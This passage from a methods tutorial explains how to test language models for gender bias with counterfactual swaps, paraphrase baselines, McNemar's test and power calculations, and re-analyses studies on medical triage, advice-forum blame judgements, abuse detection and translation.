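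McNemar's test checks whether a shift like this could be chance. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of statistical power in language research, describes it as the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same data. It works equally well for one classifier on two versions of each text. The test uses only the pairs that flipped. If gender had no consistent effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With 40 flips one way and 20 the other, the statistic is

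(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400 / 60 = 6.67

The p-value is about 0.01, meaning that 60 coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven about 1% of the time.

Statistical software offers several versions of the test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five of them on up to 100 pairs. They advise against the exact conditional and continuity-corrected versions because both miss too many real differences. They recommend the mid-p version, whose false alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5% in their 9,595 scenarios. For the triage example, the exact version gives p = 0.013, while the mid-p version and the formula above both give 0.010.

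#### If paraphrases flip 5.5%

Suppose the tester also paraphrases each original without changing anyone's gender, and 55 of the 1,000 labels flip, five fewer than under the swap. The tester can compare the two edits by applying McNemar's test again, this time to the sentences that flipped under only one of them. If 30 sentences flipped under both, then 30 flipped only under the swap and 25 only under the paraphrase. The statistic is (30 − 25)²/(30 + 25) = 0.45, and p is about 0.5, so the tester cannot conclude that swapping gender changes more labels than rewording does.

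Random sensitivity to wording does not explain a split of 40 to 20, however, because it should produce about as many flips towards "urgent" for women as for men. A consistent push towards "urgent" for women can leave the total almost the same because it creates flips in one direction and prevents some in the other.

So the tester can say that the female versions are about 2 percentage points more likely to be labelled "urgent", but not that the classifier is unusually sensitive to gender. There are two other possible explanations for the shift towards "urgent". If nearly all the originals were about men, any edit might push labels that way, which the tester can check by counting how many of the 55 paraphrase flips were towards "urgent". The classifier may also respond to the word *she* itself rather than the gender it marks, and paraphrases that leave the pronouns unchanged can't rule that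 out.

### The paraphrase baseline in practice

Yang and colleagues tested two versions of DeepSeek-R1 on medical exam questions, leaving out those in which gender was medically relevant. For the smaller version, swapping gender changed about as many answers as paraphrasing the questions with the language model GPT-5.2. The larger version behaved differently.

| Model | Flip rate, gender swap | Flip rate, paraphrase | p |
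|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

The larger model changed its answers half as often, but the gap between swaps and paraphrases was bigger. Jensen-Shannon divergence showed the same pattern, with p-values of 0.285 for the smaller model and 0.016 for the larger. The evidence of a gender effect in the larger model is modest, since the researchers ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. Still, a tester who looked only at raw flip rates would have judged the smaller model more sensitive to gender.

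#### Matching the number of changed words

A paraphrase is a fair baseline only if it changes about as much text as the swap. Yang and colleagues showed this by having GPT-5.2 paraphrase 100 patient descriptions at five levels, changing from 5% to 60% of the tokens (words or pieces of words). They then asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B whether each patient could manage at home and whether the patient should see a clinician. As more tokens changed, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on the first question and from 5% to 13% on the second. A third question, about tests and referrals, showed no trend because the model almost always answered "yes".

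To match a paraphrase to a swap, they used this procedure:

1. A program counts the tokens that the swap changes and divides by the length of the original.
2. A language model paraphrases the original, with an instruction to change the same share.
3. The program measures the result and asks for another attempt if it is more than 0.5 percentage points off.
4. After 50 attempts, the program keeps the closest paraphrase that does not exceed the target.

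In one patient's message, the swap changed only "28F" to "28M", one of 58 tokens. The matched paraphrase changed "a somewhat intense ache" to "a fairly intense ache". The procedure met its target for 98% of the paraphrases matched to gender swaps.

#### The MedPerturb re-analysis

The same 100 descriptions come from the dataset MedPerturb. Its creators reported in 2025 that edits of gender and style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated that analysis with a paraphrase baseline. They tested four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing all signs of gender, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three questions, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and five measures.

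Only five results were significant after correction for the number of tests. All five concerned colourful language and the smaller model, and none concerned gender. Gender edits also did not exceed a simpler baseline, in which the researchers added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment."

These tests were all unsigned, so they could have missed a small, consistent shift in one direction, like the one in the triage example. They show only that the gender edits did not change the outputs detectably more than paraphrasing did. In the researchers' re-analysis of DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios about decisions such as whether to approve a request, changing the person from a man to a woman raised the log-odds of "yes" by 0.21 for the smaller model and 0.33 for the larger one. Neither result exceeded the paraphrase baseline after correction, but these tests also ignored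 direction.

#### Variation between runs

Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each version of the MedPerturb descriptions to measure how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Swapping gender changed answers more than repetition alone would on two of the three questions for the larger model and on none for the smaller model.

Repetition is a weaker baseline than paraphrasing. Across all four edits, the effect of the edit exceeded the variation between runs in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but it also exceeded the effect of paraphrasing in only two of those 14. The two comparisons used different statistics, so some of the drop from 14 to two may come from the method. A tester needs both baselines if the model's answers vary between runs. If the label probabilities are available, the tester can compare those instead of the answers, because they don't depend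 on which answer the model samples.

### A directional effect that rarely changes the label

A signed measure can detect a small but consistent shift, such as the one Yang and colleagues found in biographies of professors and nurses. They used 4,472 biographies, with equal numbers of women and men in each profession. For each biography, they took the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" for the swapped version and subtracted the log-odds for a matched paraphrase of the original. They then regressed this difference on the direction of the swap, coded +1 for swaps to female and −1 for swaps to male. Their equation had no *k*, but a constant effect of editing does not bias β because there were equal numbers of swaps in each direction.

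| Model | β, in log-odds of "professor" | Flip rate, swap minus paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.524 | +0.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.485 | +0.7 points |

A shift of −0.5 multiplies the odds of "professor" by about 0.61, which would lower a probability of 50% to 38%. But the log-odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, so most biographies were far from the threshold. At log-odds of 15, the probability of "professor" is above 99.9999%, and subtracting 0.5 makes no practical difference.

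Such a shift will hardly affect a system that acts only on the label. It could matter if the system ranks people by score, or if the texts contain less evidence about the person's job, so that more scores lie close to the threshold.

The flip rate also needs more data than β does to detect the effect. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the excess flip rate for Qwen3-8B was 0.3 points and no longer significant (p = 0.093), while β was −0.551 and still highly significant.

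### Controls and limits of the method

A strict baseline could hide real effects, so Yang and colleagues also tested a question whose answer should clearly change with the patient's gender. They swapped the gender and asked the two Llama models, "Is this patient male?" The answers flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger, which were 84 and 96 percentage points above the paraphrase baseline.

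As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older, which should have no effect. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant difference from paraphrasing, and the fifth had a p-value just below 0.05. With five measures, one borderline result is not surprising.

In simulations with gender effects of known size, the tests gave false alarms 4.3% of the time when there was no effect, close to the intended 5%. Measures based on probabilities, such as Jensen-Shannon divergence, reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed.

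The method still has limits:

- A paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, especially in medical text, where a small change of emphasis can matter. This inflates the baseline and makes a real gender effect harder to detect.
- The medical experiments used small datasets, so a result that is not significant doesn't show that there is no effect.
- Measures based on probabilities require access to the model's label probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide.

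*Sense and Sensitivity*, which shares authors with MedPerturb, instead compares language models with physicians. When the researchers swapped or removed the patient's gender, physicians' agreement with the reference answers fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any question. The average fall was 2.2 points for Llama 3.3 but 15.0 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Some models are therefore less stable than doctors, which matters to anyone deploying them, but gender may not be the cause, because doctors may also be less affected by rewording in general. Qwen2.5's accuracy on whether a patient needs a visit fell from 92.7% to 79.1% after swaps and to 76.8% after removal, and changes of tone lowered it even more.

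### A separate baseline for each swap

Because flip rate is linked to the number of changed words, each swap needs paraphrases matched to its own number of changes. In "Mrs Clark told her husband that she had hired his sister", the subject-only swap changes 3 of the 11 words and the full swap changes 6. The full swap would probably flip more labels even if the classifier ignored gender and responded only to the number of changed words. The figures below are invented.

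| Swap | Flip rate | Matched paraphrase | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-only | 7% | 4% | 3 points |
| Full | 9% | 8% | 1 point |

The full swap has the higher flip rate, but the subject-only swap has the larger excess. This can happen when the effects of the two people's genders partly cancel in the full swap. A tester who used one set of paraphrases, with a flip rate of 4%, for both swaps would get an excess of 5 points for the full swap and draw the opposite conclusion.

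It is hard to write a paraphrase that changes as many words as the swap when the sentence is short. A full swap of the Mrs Clark sentence changes six words and leaves only five (*Clark*, *told*, *that*, *had* and *hired*), so no paraphrase can replace six words one for one without touching the gendered ones. Even with longer texts, the program that Yang and colleagues used met only 22% of its targets when the edit changed more than a fifth of the tokens. Two solutions are to test longer texts, in which gendered words make up a small share, or to use a control like the one in Counter-GAP, in which only the names move.

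### When the surrounding words change

A result for one pair may not hold for a very similar pair. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) studied this in film-review classifiers in *Double Perturbation*. They replaced up to six words in a review, searching for a version whose label would flip if one word were swapped for a listed synonym. For BERT, they found such a version for 98.7% of the 872 reviews, after changing an average of 1.4 words. They searched for the worst case, so this figure does not show how often ordinary rewording has such an effect.

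For gender, they used averages instead of the worst case. They trained a small neural network to classify sentiment and selected test sentences on which it looked almost neutral, meaning that swapping a gendered word changed its score by less than 0.005. They used a language model to replace up to three other words in each sentence with plausible alternatives, without adding gendered words. They then made a gender-swapped copy of each new sentence.

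The new pairs revealed differences that the original pairs had not. There were only two original sentences for *actor* and *actress*, and the average difference slightly favoured *actor*. The average over 141,780 variations of those sentences favoured *actress*. Most other word pairs also showed a clear difference in the varied sentences, in line with the results on the full test set.

The classifier was simple by today's standards, but any classifier whose response to gender depends on context has the same problem. Testers can vary the surrounding words to see whether a result is stable. However, all 141,780 variations came from two sentences, so they provide little evidence of how the classifier treats *actor* and *actress* in other kinds of sentence. New, unrelated sentences provide more.

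### How many pairs to use

The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the effect and on how much the differences vary. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it also applies to one classifier on two versions of each text:

N = (2.80 × σ / δ)²

δ is the smallest average difference the tester wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions. The constant 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for a significance level of 5%, and 0.84, for a power of 80%. Power is the probability of detecting an average difference of δ if it exists, and 80% is the usual minimum.

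For labels, each pair contributes +1, −1 or 0, depending on whether it flips and in which direction. The variance σ² is the flip rate minus the square of the net shift. In the triage example, σ² is 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596, so N is about 1,170. The example's 1,000 pairs were slightly too few for 80% power, although the test happened to give a significant result.

| Net shift to detect | Pairs needed if 6% flip | Pairs needed if 15% flip |
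|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 290 | 730 |
| 2 points | 1,170 | 2,940 |
| 1 point | 4,700 | 11,800 |
| 0.5 points | 18,800 | 47,100 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. A classifier that is sensitive to every small edit also needs more pairs, because random changes in its predictions obscure the consistent ones.

Showing that swaps flip more labels than the paraphrase baseline can take even more pairs. In the triage example, the swap flipped 6.0% of labels and the paraphrase flipped 5.5%, with 3% flipping under both. Detecting that 0.5-point difference would take about 17,300 sentences, each with a swapped copy and a paraphrase. Comparing scores usually takes fewer pairs than comparing labels. If the signed score differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, about 785 pairs are enough to detect an average difference of 0.01.

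These numbers assume that the pairs are independent. Pairs made from the same template or sentence tend to give similar results, so each adds less information. A standard correction multiplies the number of pairs needed by 1 + (m − 1)r, where *m* is the number of pairs per template and *r* is the correlation between their differences. With 20 pairs per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,170 pairs become about 3,400. Kotawala found that on a large exam-style benchmark, four of nine comparisons between neighbouring models in the rankings had too few questions for 80% power, and this rose to six after accounting for correlation between questions on the same subject.

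## Whose gender changes the output

Sharma and colleagues applied the four-version design to 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether the writer was at fault. They kept posts in which the writer was in conflict with exactly one other person, the text gave both people's genders, and at least 70% of the votes agreed. The language model GPT-4o rewrote the posts so that each had a version for all four combinations of genders. Four other models then judged whether the writer was at fault.

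Three crowdworkers rated each of 100 rewritten posts, with averages of 4.2 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.4 for coherence. Most readers found an inconsistency in only 2.8% of the posts. The researchers also audited 50 rewrites. All 50 showed the other person's intended gender, but only 46 showed the writer's. Such failures make the writer's gender appear to affect the output slightly less than it does.

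### Flips and net shifts

Changing one person's gender flipped between 5.2% (Llama 3.1 70B) and 19.1% (Qwen 32B) of verdicts. The table shows the results separately for the writer and the other person. The net shift is the share of verdicts that moved in women's favour minus the share that moved against them, in percentage points. A verdict moves in women's favour if the model blames the writer less when the writer is a woman, or more when the other person is a woman.

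| Model | Writer changed: flip rate | Writer changed: net shift | Other person changed: flip rate | Other person changed: net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 9.4% | 1.6 | 12.0% | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.4% | 1.0 | 6.0% | 3.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 17.6% | 1.1 | 20.5% | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 6.2% | 0.9 | 6.5% | 2.6 |

The flip rates for the two people are similar, but the net shift is three to nine times larger when the other person's gender changes. A tester who reported only flip rates would miss most of this difference.

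Many of the verdict flips after a gender change are probably random. Sharma and colleagues ran all four versions of 150 posts five times each, and 90% to 93% of GPT-5 mini's verdicts matched the majority verdict for the same text. When five runs split four to one, four of the ten pairs of runs disagree, and when they split three to two, six pairs do. Two runs of GPT-5 mini on an identical text therefore disagree roughly 10% to 20% of the time, about as often as its verdicts flipped after a gender change (10.7% overall) or more often. The same holds for the DeepSeek model. Verdicts from Llama and Qwen flipped more often after a gender change than random variation between runs would explain.

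The study has no paraphrase baseline, so it cannot show whether changing gender words flips more verdicts than other rewording does. The net shifts are better evidence of a gender effect, because random flips go in both directions about equally often.

### Effects on the odds of blame

The regression estimates how changing each person's gender affects the log-odds that a model blames the writer. For GPT-5 mini, making the writer a woman changes the log-odds by −0.43, which multiplies the odds of blame by 0.65. Making the other person a woman changes them by +2.22, which multiplies the odds by 9.2. The interaction is −0.01, so the two effects add up. None of the four models had a statistically significant interaction.

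GPT-5 mini blamed the writer in 14% of posts when both people were men and in 23% when the other person was a woman. Those percentages correspond to an odds ratio of only about 1.8, compared with the ninefold increase in the regression. The regression figure is higher because it estimates the change for an individual post with its own starting level. As with the biographies of professors and nurses, most posts are too far from the threshold for the change to alter the verdict.

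On a sample of 15% of the posts, the models also rated the other person 0.42 to 0.50 points more deserving of sympathy, on a ten-point scale, when that person was a woman rather than a man in the same position, and 0.34 to 0.55 points less responsible for the conflict. In three of the four models, verdicts were more likely to turn against the writer when changing the other person to a woman had raised that person's reasonableness rating. This association does not show that the ratings caused the verdicts.

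The effect of the other person's gender was stronger in conflicts about communication and relationships, and weaker in family conflicts. It also persisted when the researchers told three of the models to answer as people from 19 countries.

### What each swap would have reported

If the writer is the subject, the regression coefficients show what a tester would have found with each kind of swap. The table lists changes in the log-odds of blame, and the writer always changes from a man to a woman.

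| Model | Other person a woman: subject-only swap | Other person a woman: full swap | Other person a man: subject-only swap | Other person a man: full swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | −0.44 | −2.65 | −0.43 | +1.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.53 | −2.82 | −0.73 | +1.56 |
| Qwen 32B | −0.12 | −1.09 | −0.09 | +0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | −0.43 | −1.54 | −0.30 | +0.81 |

When a man is in conflict with a woman, the subject-only swap for GPT-5 mini adds the writer's effect and the interaction, giving −0.43 − 0.01 = −0.44. The full swap also turns the other person into a man, which removes the 2.22 effect of that person being a woman, giving −0.43 − 2.22 = −2.65. If both people start as men, the full swap turns both into women and gives −0.43 + 2.22 − 0.01 = +1.78.

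Changing the other person from a woman to a man accounts for 84% of the −2.65, so a tester who saw only the total could easily overestimate how lenient GPT-5 mini is towards women who describe their own behaviour. A tester who used full swaps on conflicts between two men would find +1.78 and might conclude that the model is harsh towards women, even though its response to the writer's gender is practically the same in both cases. If 40% of the conflicts in a collection were between a man and a woman and the rest were between people of the same gender, the two results would cancel and full swaps would show almost no effect on average.

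When a man is in conflict with a woman, GPT-5 mini labels him at fault in 23% of posts. The subject-only swap lowers this to 21% and the full swap to 13%.

#### A benchmark that mixes the two swaps

This misreading also occurs in published work. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 1,298 scenarios in which a first-person narrator describes their own bad behaviour and asks for advice. Another model then scored the advice, partly on how often it put all the blame on the narrator.

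In the scenarios about couples, the narrator who says "I am a man" has a girlfriend and the one who says "I am a woman" has a boyfriend, so both people's genders change. In the scenarios about public conflicts, only the narrator's gender changes, and the other person's is unstated. In both sets, the models put the full blame on male narrators more often than female narrators, by 23 percentage points for couples and 6 points for public conflicts. Si and colleagues attribute both gaps to the narrator's gender and suggest that the gap is smaller for public conflicts because the models have no relationship to comment on.

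The partner's gender is another possible cause of the difference. The narrator hurts a woman in one version of each couple scenario and a man in the other, and the results of Sharma and colleagues suggest that the gender of the person hurt can matter more than the narrator's. The two sets describe different kinds of behaviour, so comparing them cannot show whether the partner's gender caused the difference. Rerunning the couple scenarios with "my partner" in both versions would help, although a model may still infer the partner's gender.

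#### From long posts to sentences

The coefficients may not carry over to single sentences. The median post is about 350 words long, and the subject is the first-person narrator rather than a grammatical subject such as Mrs Clark. The narrator's gender may appear only once while many words mark the other person's, as in the post about contact lenses. In the Mrs Clark sentence, half of the gendered words refer to the subject, so a classifier might respond more strongly to her gender than the blame study suggests.

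The narrator's coefficient also includes the effect of changing the gender of any partner who was not part of the conflict. The other person's coefficient is a cleaner measure because nobody else's gender changes with theirs.

### Changing only the victim

In a much simpler test, the victim's gender also had a large effect on some models' answers. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The question does not mention who would do it, so only the victim's gender can change. They asked each question 50 times, and the models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

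| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

GPT-5.5 treated the two genders very differently for both abuse and torture, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only for abuse. Mistral Small 4 showed a significant difference only for torture. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V4-Flash each gave the same answer every time, with scores at opposite ends of the scale, where a small effect of gender would not be visible.

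Asking 50 times measures how much the answers vary between runs, but it still tests only one sentence per condition. The difference between *abuse* and *torture* in Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how much a single verb can change the answers. The results therefore show that a victim's gender can have a large effect in recent models, but not how large the effect is across ordinary texts.

### Detecting violence between partners

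Prama and colleagues found a different pattern when they asked models to recognise violence between partners. In their 475 posts, the narrator is the victim, so the model assesses the other person's behaviour. A program swapped pronouns, family terms, gender tags and some names to produce the four versions of each post. The models answered a set of questions about each version, including whether it described violence or abuse by a partner and whether the perpetrator intended to exert power and control.

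The odds ratios below are for a "yes" on the first question. An odds ratio above 1 means the change makes "yes" more likely. The first and third columns come directly from the regression, and the others combine its terms.

| Model | Perpetrator made female, victim male | Perpetrator made female, victim female | Victim made female, perpetrator male | Victim made female, perpetrator female | Full swap to female victim and male perpetrator |
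|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.71 | 1.80 |
| Grok 3 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.33 |
| Llama 4 | 0.77 | 1.49 | 0.79 | 1.52 | 1.02 |

When the victim is a man, making the perpetrator female consistently lowers the odds that a model detects abuse. When the victim is a woman, it still lowers the odds in Grok 3, but makes little difference in the GPT model and raises them in Llama 4. Prama and colleagues' description of a female perpetrator as a consistent negative predictor of abuse detection therefore holds only for male victims.

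For the GPT model, a full swap from a male victim and female perpetrator to the reverse raises the odds by 80%. The increase comes from making the perpetrator male, so it is not evidence that the model treats female victims as more credible. When the perpetrator is a man in both versions, making the victim female slightly lowers the odds, and the change is not statistically significant.

The same pattern appeared when the models assessed the perpetrator's intent. With a male victim, making the perpetrator female multiplied the odds of "yes" by 0.37 for the GPT model, 0.73 for Grok 3 and 0.68 for Llama 4.

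The study also tested Gemini 3, but those results are hard to trust. Gemini 3's percentages for two women and for two men are identical on all ten questions, and its odds ratios also imply that they are equal. Most likely, the same set of answers appears twice in the data.

Other reasons for caution are that Prama and colleagues report no check on the rewritten posts and had no expert labels to show which answers were right. They also ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, which allows answers to vary, without measuring that variation.

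#### Why the two studies disagree

In the blame study, the models were harsher when the person affected was a woman. In the violence study, none of the three models in the table was more likely to recognise abuse by a man when the victim was a woman. For GPT and Grok 3, the perpetrator's gender mattered more than the victim's.

One explanation is that the tasks are different. A model may sympathise more with women in everyday conflicts and still associate abuse with male perpetrators. Another explanation is that the narrator's gender is less visible in both sets of posts. The narrator is the person being judged in one study and the victim in the other, and their gender usually has the smaller effect in both.

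A tester could compare these explanations by rewriting some posts in the third person and marking both people's genders equally often. If visibility is the cause, the gap between the two effects should shrink.

### Earlier tests of moral judgement

By 2024, researchers were finding that language models favoured women in moral judgements. Bajaj and colleagues, whose pairs mix the two kinds of swap, told annotators to change the main character's gender and to change a supporting character's only "if the story needs it". This instruction produced several kinds of pair.

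| Male version | Female version | Who changes |
|---|---|---|
| Josh waits outside Penelope's house to drive her to work. | Ashley waits outside Mike's house to drive him to work. | Both people |
| Ken tells Officer Pete that his wife texted him about an emergency. | Emily tells Officer Pete that her husband texted her about an emergency. | The driver and spouse, but not the officer |
| Thomas waits for his boyfriend Mike to reply. | Tanya waits for her girlfriend Rachel to reply. | Both people, from two men to two women |

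The first story does not say that Josh and Penelope are a couple, so an annotator could also have left Penelope unchanged. In the formula for two people, the first pair measures *b* − *c* and the third measures *b* + *c* + *d*.

The models gave the two versions of a story different moral judgements in 5.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 24.0% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) of the 908 pairs. In 63% to 88% of those cases, the female main character received the more favourable judgement. For most models, judgements changed most often in stories about romantic relationships, where the annotators often had to change a partner's gender as well.

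The rates are not estimates for ordinary stories. Bajaj and colleagues started with about 166,000 scenarios and used a related model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, to find those where its moral judgement was uncertain or changed with gender. Fewer than 1% made it into the final set.

They also tested how sensitive GPT-3.5 was to changes unrelated to gender, using 100 male and 100 female stories. Giving the main character another name of the same gender changed the judgement in 14% of the male stories and 12% of the female ones. Rewording the question as well raised this to 23% and 16%. The researchers present these results as evidence of robustness, but much of the 24.0% could be general instability, so the direction of the changes is again stronger evidence than their number.

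Levy and colleagues avoided one of these problems by always exchanging the two spouses' names. All thirteen models sided with women more often than with men in the same position. The models also tended to side with the spouse in the traditionally female role, such as one whose partner insists that they stay home with the children, even when that spouse was a man. A preference for a role can therefore look like a preference for a gender unless the test varies the two separately.

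### Same-sex couples

Changing the gender of one partner in a couple also changes whether the couple is same-sex, and there is evidence that language systems handle same-sex couples differently. Stewart and Mihalcea (2024), in *Whose wife is it anyway?*, tested three commercial translation services on Spanish sentences such as "La abogada besó a su esposa". *Abogada* means a female lawyer, so the correct translation is "The lawyer kissed her wife", but Google Translate produced "his wife".

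The sentences combined 100 occupations with five romantic situations, in Spanish, French and Italian. The most accurate of the three services, Amazon's, chose the right pronoun in every sentence about a different-sex couple but in only 51% of those about same-sex couples. Accuracy on same-sex sentences also varied with the occupation, averaging 15% across the services for judges and 66% for athletes.

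These services translated text instead of classifying it, and Stewart and Mihalcea ran their tests around 2023. But the errors show that a system can override an explicitly stated gender and produce a more familiar couple. If a classifier did something similar with "Mr Clark told his husband", a subject-only swap would not have its intended effect.

A model may also assign a gender to a partner when the text does not state one. In generated text about a nurse and a partner, *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) found scores of 0.990 out of 1 for heterosexual couples and 0.000 for same-sex couples without further prompting. When the researchers supplied the words "his partner", making the nurse a man, the same-sex scores rose. Using *partner* in both versions of a pair therefore does not guarantee that the model treats both as the same kind of relationship.

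Rewriting models can make such assumptions too. In one *ProText* example, a writer whose gender was not given said that Emma had broken up with them, and Gemini referred to Emma as "his partner". GPT-4o, which wrote the versions for the blame study, made similar mistakes. If the rewrites that failed to show the writer's gender were mostly about same-sex couples, the comparison would be less reliable for those posts.

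#### Does this explain the blame results?

The interaction in the blame study provides a first check on whether a model responds to the two people having the same gender. If a model added the same amount, *e*, to the log-odds of blame whenever they did, the interaction would be 2*e*. For GPT-5 mini, the interaction is −0.01, so *e* would be −0.005, which is negligible. The largest interaction, 0.20 for Llama 3.1 70B, would make *e* only 0.10, compared with an effect of 2.09 for the other person's gender.

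This check can fail if a model treats male and female couples in opposite ways. Let *m* be the extra log-odds for two men and *f* the extra for two women. The interaction is then *m* + *f*, which is 0 if the model is more lenient towards male couples and equally harsh towards female ones. But *m* also affects both of the other coefficients, because the comparison starts from two men:

writer's coefficient = effect of the writer's gender − *m*

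other person's coefficient = effect of the other person's gender − *m*

Repeating the analysis on only the 6,855 non-romantic posts avoids this problem. The other person's coefficient remained positive and significant in all four models, ranging from 0.72 for Qwen to 1.44 for Llama. The writer's coefficient remained negative and significant in three models. For Qwen it was −0.13, just short of significance (p = 0.057).

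Llama's results also suggest that the effect is larger when couples are included because Llama responds more strongly to a woman on the other side of a conflict when she is the writer's partner. Without couples, the other person's coefficient fell from 2.09 to 1.44, while the writer's hardly changed, from −0.73 to −0.77. This explanation is simpler than special treatment of male couples, which would have moved both coefficients by the same amount. The comparison is approximate, because the scale of the coefficients depends partly on how much the posts in each set differ.

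## Which kinds of gendered word change the output

Swapping pronouns may change a classifier's output even when swapping titles or names does not, so the result of a test depends on which kinds of gendered word the tester swaps.

### Early tests pooled the words

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) tested 219 systems that 50 teams had entered in a competition. Each system rated tweets from 0 to 1, either for overall sentiment or for the strength of one emotion. Kiritchenko and Mohammad filled eleven templates, such as "I made ___ feel angry", with ten pairs of phrases, including *her* and *him*, *this woman* and *this man*, and *my aunt* and *my uncle*. They also compared the average score for 20 female names with the average for 20 male names. The table shows how many systems gave significantly higher scores to one gender.

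| Task | Higher for female | Higher for male | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Sentiment | 22 | 9 | 5 |

The differences were small on average, at most 0.03 among the systems with a significant result, although one pair differed by 0.34. A system could be sensitive to the gendered words and still have no significant result, because its differences went in both directions and cancelled out. In the 12 such systems for anger, the two sentences in a pair typically differed by about 0.04, roughly twice as much as in the systems with a significant result. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), a newer test of generated text, also found that changing the pronoun changed the sentiment in many cases, with no consistent direction.

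Kiritchenko and Mohammad's published totals combine pronouns, nouns and names, so they don't show which kind of word had the largest effect. Their simplest system used only the individual words of its training tweets, and its largest and smallest differences on the gender pairs were 0.09 to 0.2 apart, depending on the task. If it added up a weight for each word, as simple systems of this kind usually do, a given word pair would produce nearly the same difference in every template, so most of that range would come from differences between the word pairs.

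Park and colleagues also pooled their word pairs, but they varied the word representations that the abuse classifiers started with. When one network learned its representations only from the sexism data, the rates at which it wrongly flagged harmless female and male sentences differed by 13.6 percentage points. The gap was 28.4 points when the network started with representations learned from Wikipedia, and it also grew for the two other networks they tested. One possible reason is that such representations place related words close together, so an association learned for *woman* can spread to female words that are rare in the training tweets.

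### Longer word lists and larger differences

Jentzsch and Turan compared three swap lists. They trained sentiment classifiers based on seven public models of the BERT family and used each list to make one-gender versions of 25,000 film reviews. The shortest list had five pairs of pronouns, the middle one had 17 pairs modelled on earlier, family-centred lists, and the full list had 341 pairs. The result is older, since the underlying models date from 2018 and 2019.

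The table gives the average differences for four of the classifiers, all trained on unaltered reviews. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a positive signed difference means a higher score for the female version. (Jentzsch and Turan subtract in the other order, so their published signs are the opposite.)

| Model | Absolute: pronouns | Absolute: 17 pairs | Absolute: 341 pairs | Signed: pronouns | Signed: 17 pairs | Signed: 341 pairs |
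|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.0016 | 0.0027 | 0.0046 | −0.0008 | −0.0011 | −0.0029 |
| BERT large | 0.0021 | 0.0051 | 0.0068 | +0.0011 | +0.0023 | −0.0007 |
| ALBERT base | 0.0024 | 0.0068 | 0.0074 | −0.0007 | −0.0001 | +0.0019 |
| ALBERT large | 0.0056 | 0.0113 | 0.0143 | −0.0056 | −0.0095 | −0.0114 |

In all seven models, a longer word list gave a larger absolute difference, and the full list gave two to three times the difference of the pronoun list. But even the largest difference, 0.0143, is only about 1.4% of the scale. All the differences in the table were statistically significant, but with 25,000 reviews, very small differences can be.

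For two of the seven models, the list also affected which version scored higher. BERT large scored the female versions higher with either of the shorter lists but lower with the full list. If the effects of the words are additive, the words outside the pronoun list changed BERT large's average signed difference by −0.0018, enough to reverse the sign. ALBERT base changed in the opposite direction. The other five models scored the male versions higher with every list.

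Jentzsch and Turan conclude that all the kinds of word they tested carry bias, but there are other possible reasons why the score difference grows with list length. With the pronoun list, about 35% of reviews received the same score in both versions, probably because they contained no listed pronoun. With the full list, 17% did. Without these reviews, the average difference is still 1.5 to 2.6 times as large with the full list as with the pronoun list.

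The full list also changes about twice as many words, because pronouns make up roughly half of the occurrences of its words. Without a paraphrase baseline matched to each list, the effect of gender cannot be separated from the effect of changing more text. Some entries also change more than gender. For example, the list pairs *guy* with *gal*, a much rarer word, and *guy* and *guys* together occur almost 14,000 times in the reviews.

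A longer list can also change the gender of more people, such as the sister in the Mrs Clark sentence. To compare kinds of word without this problem, a tester can write sentences about one person that show gender in only one place:

| Kind of word | Female version | Male version |
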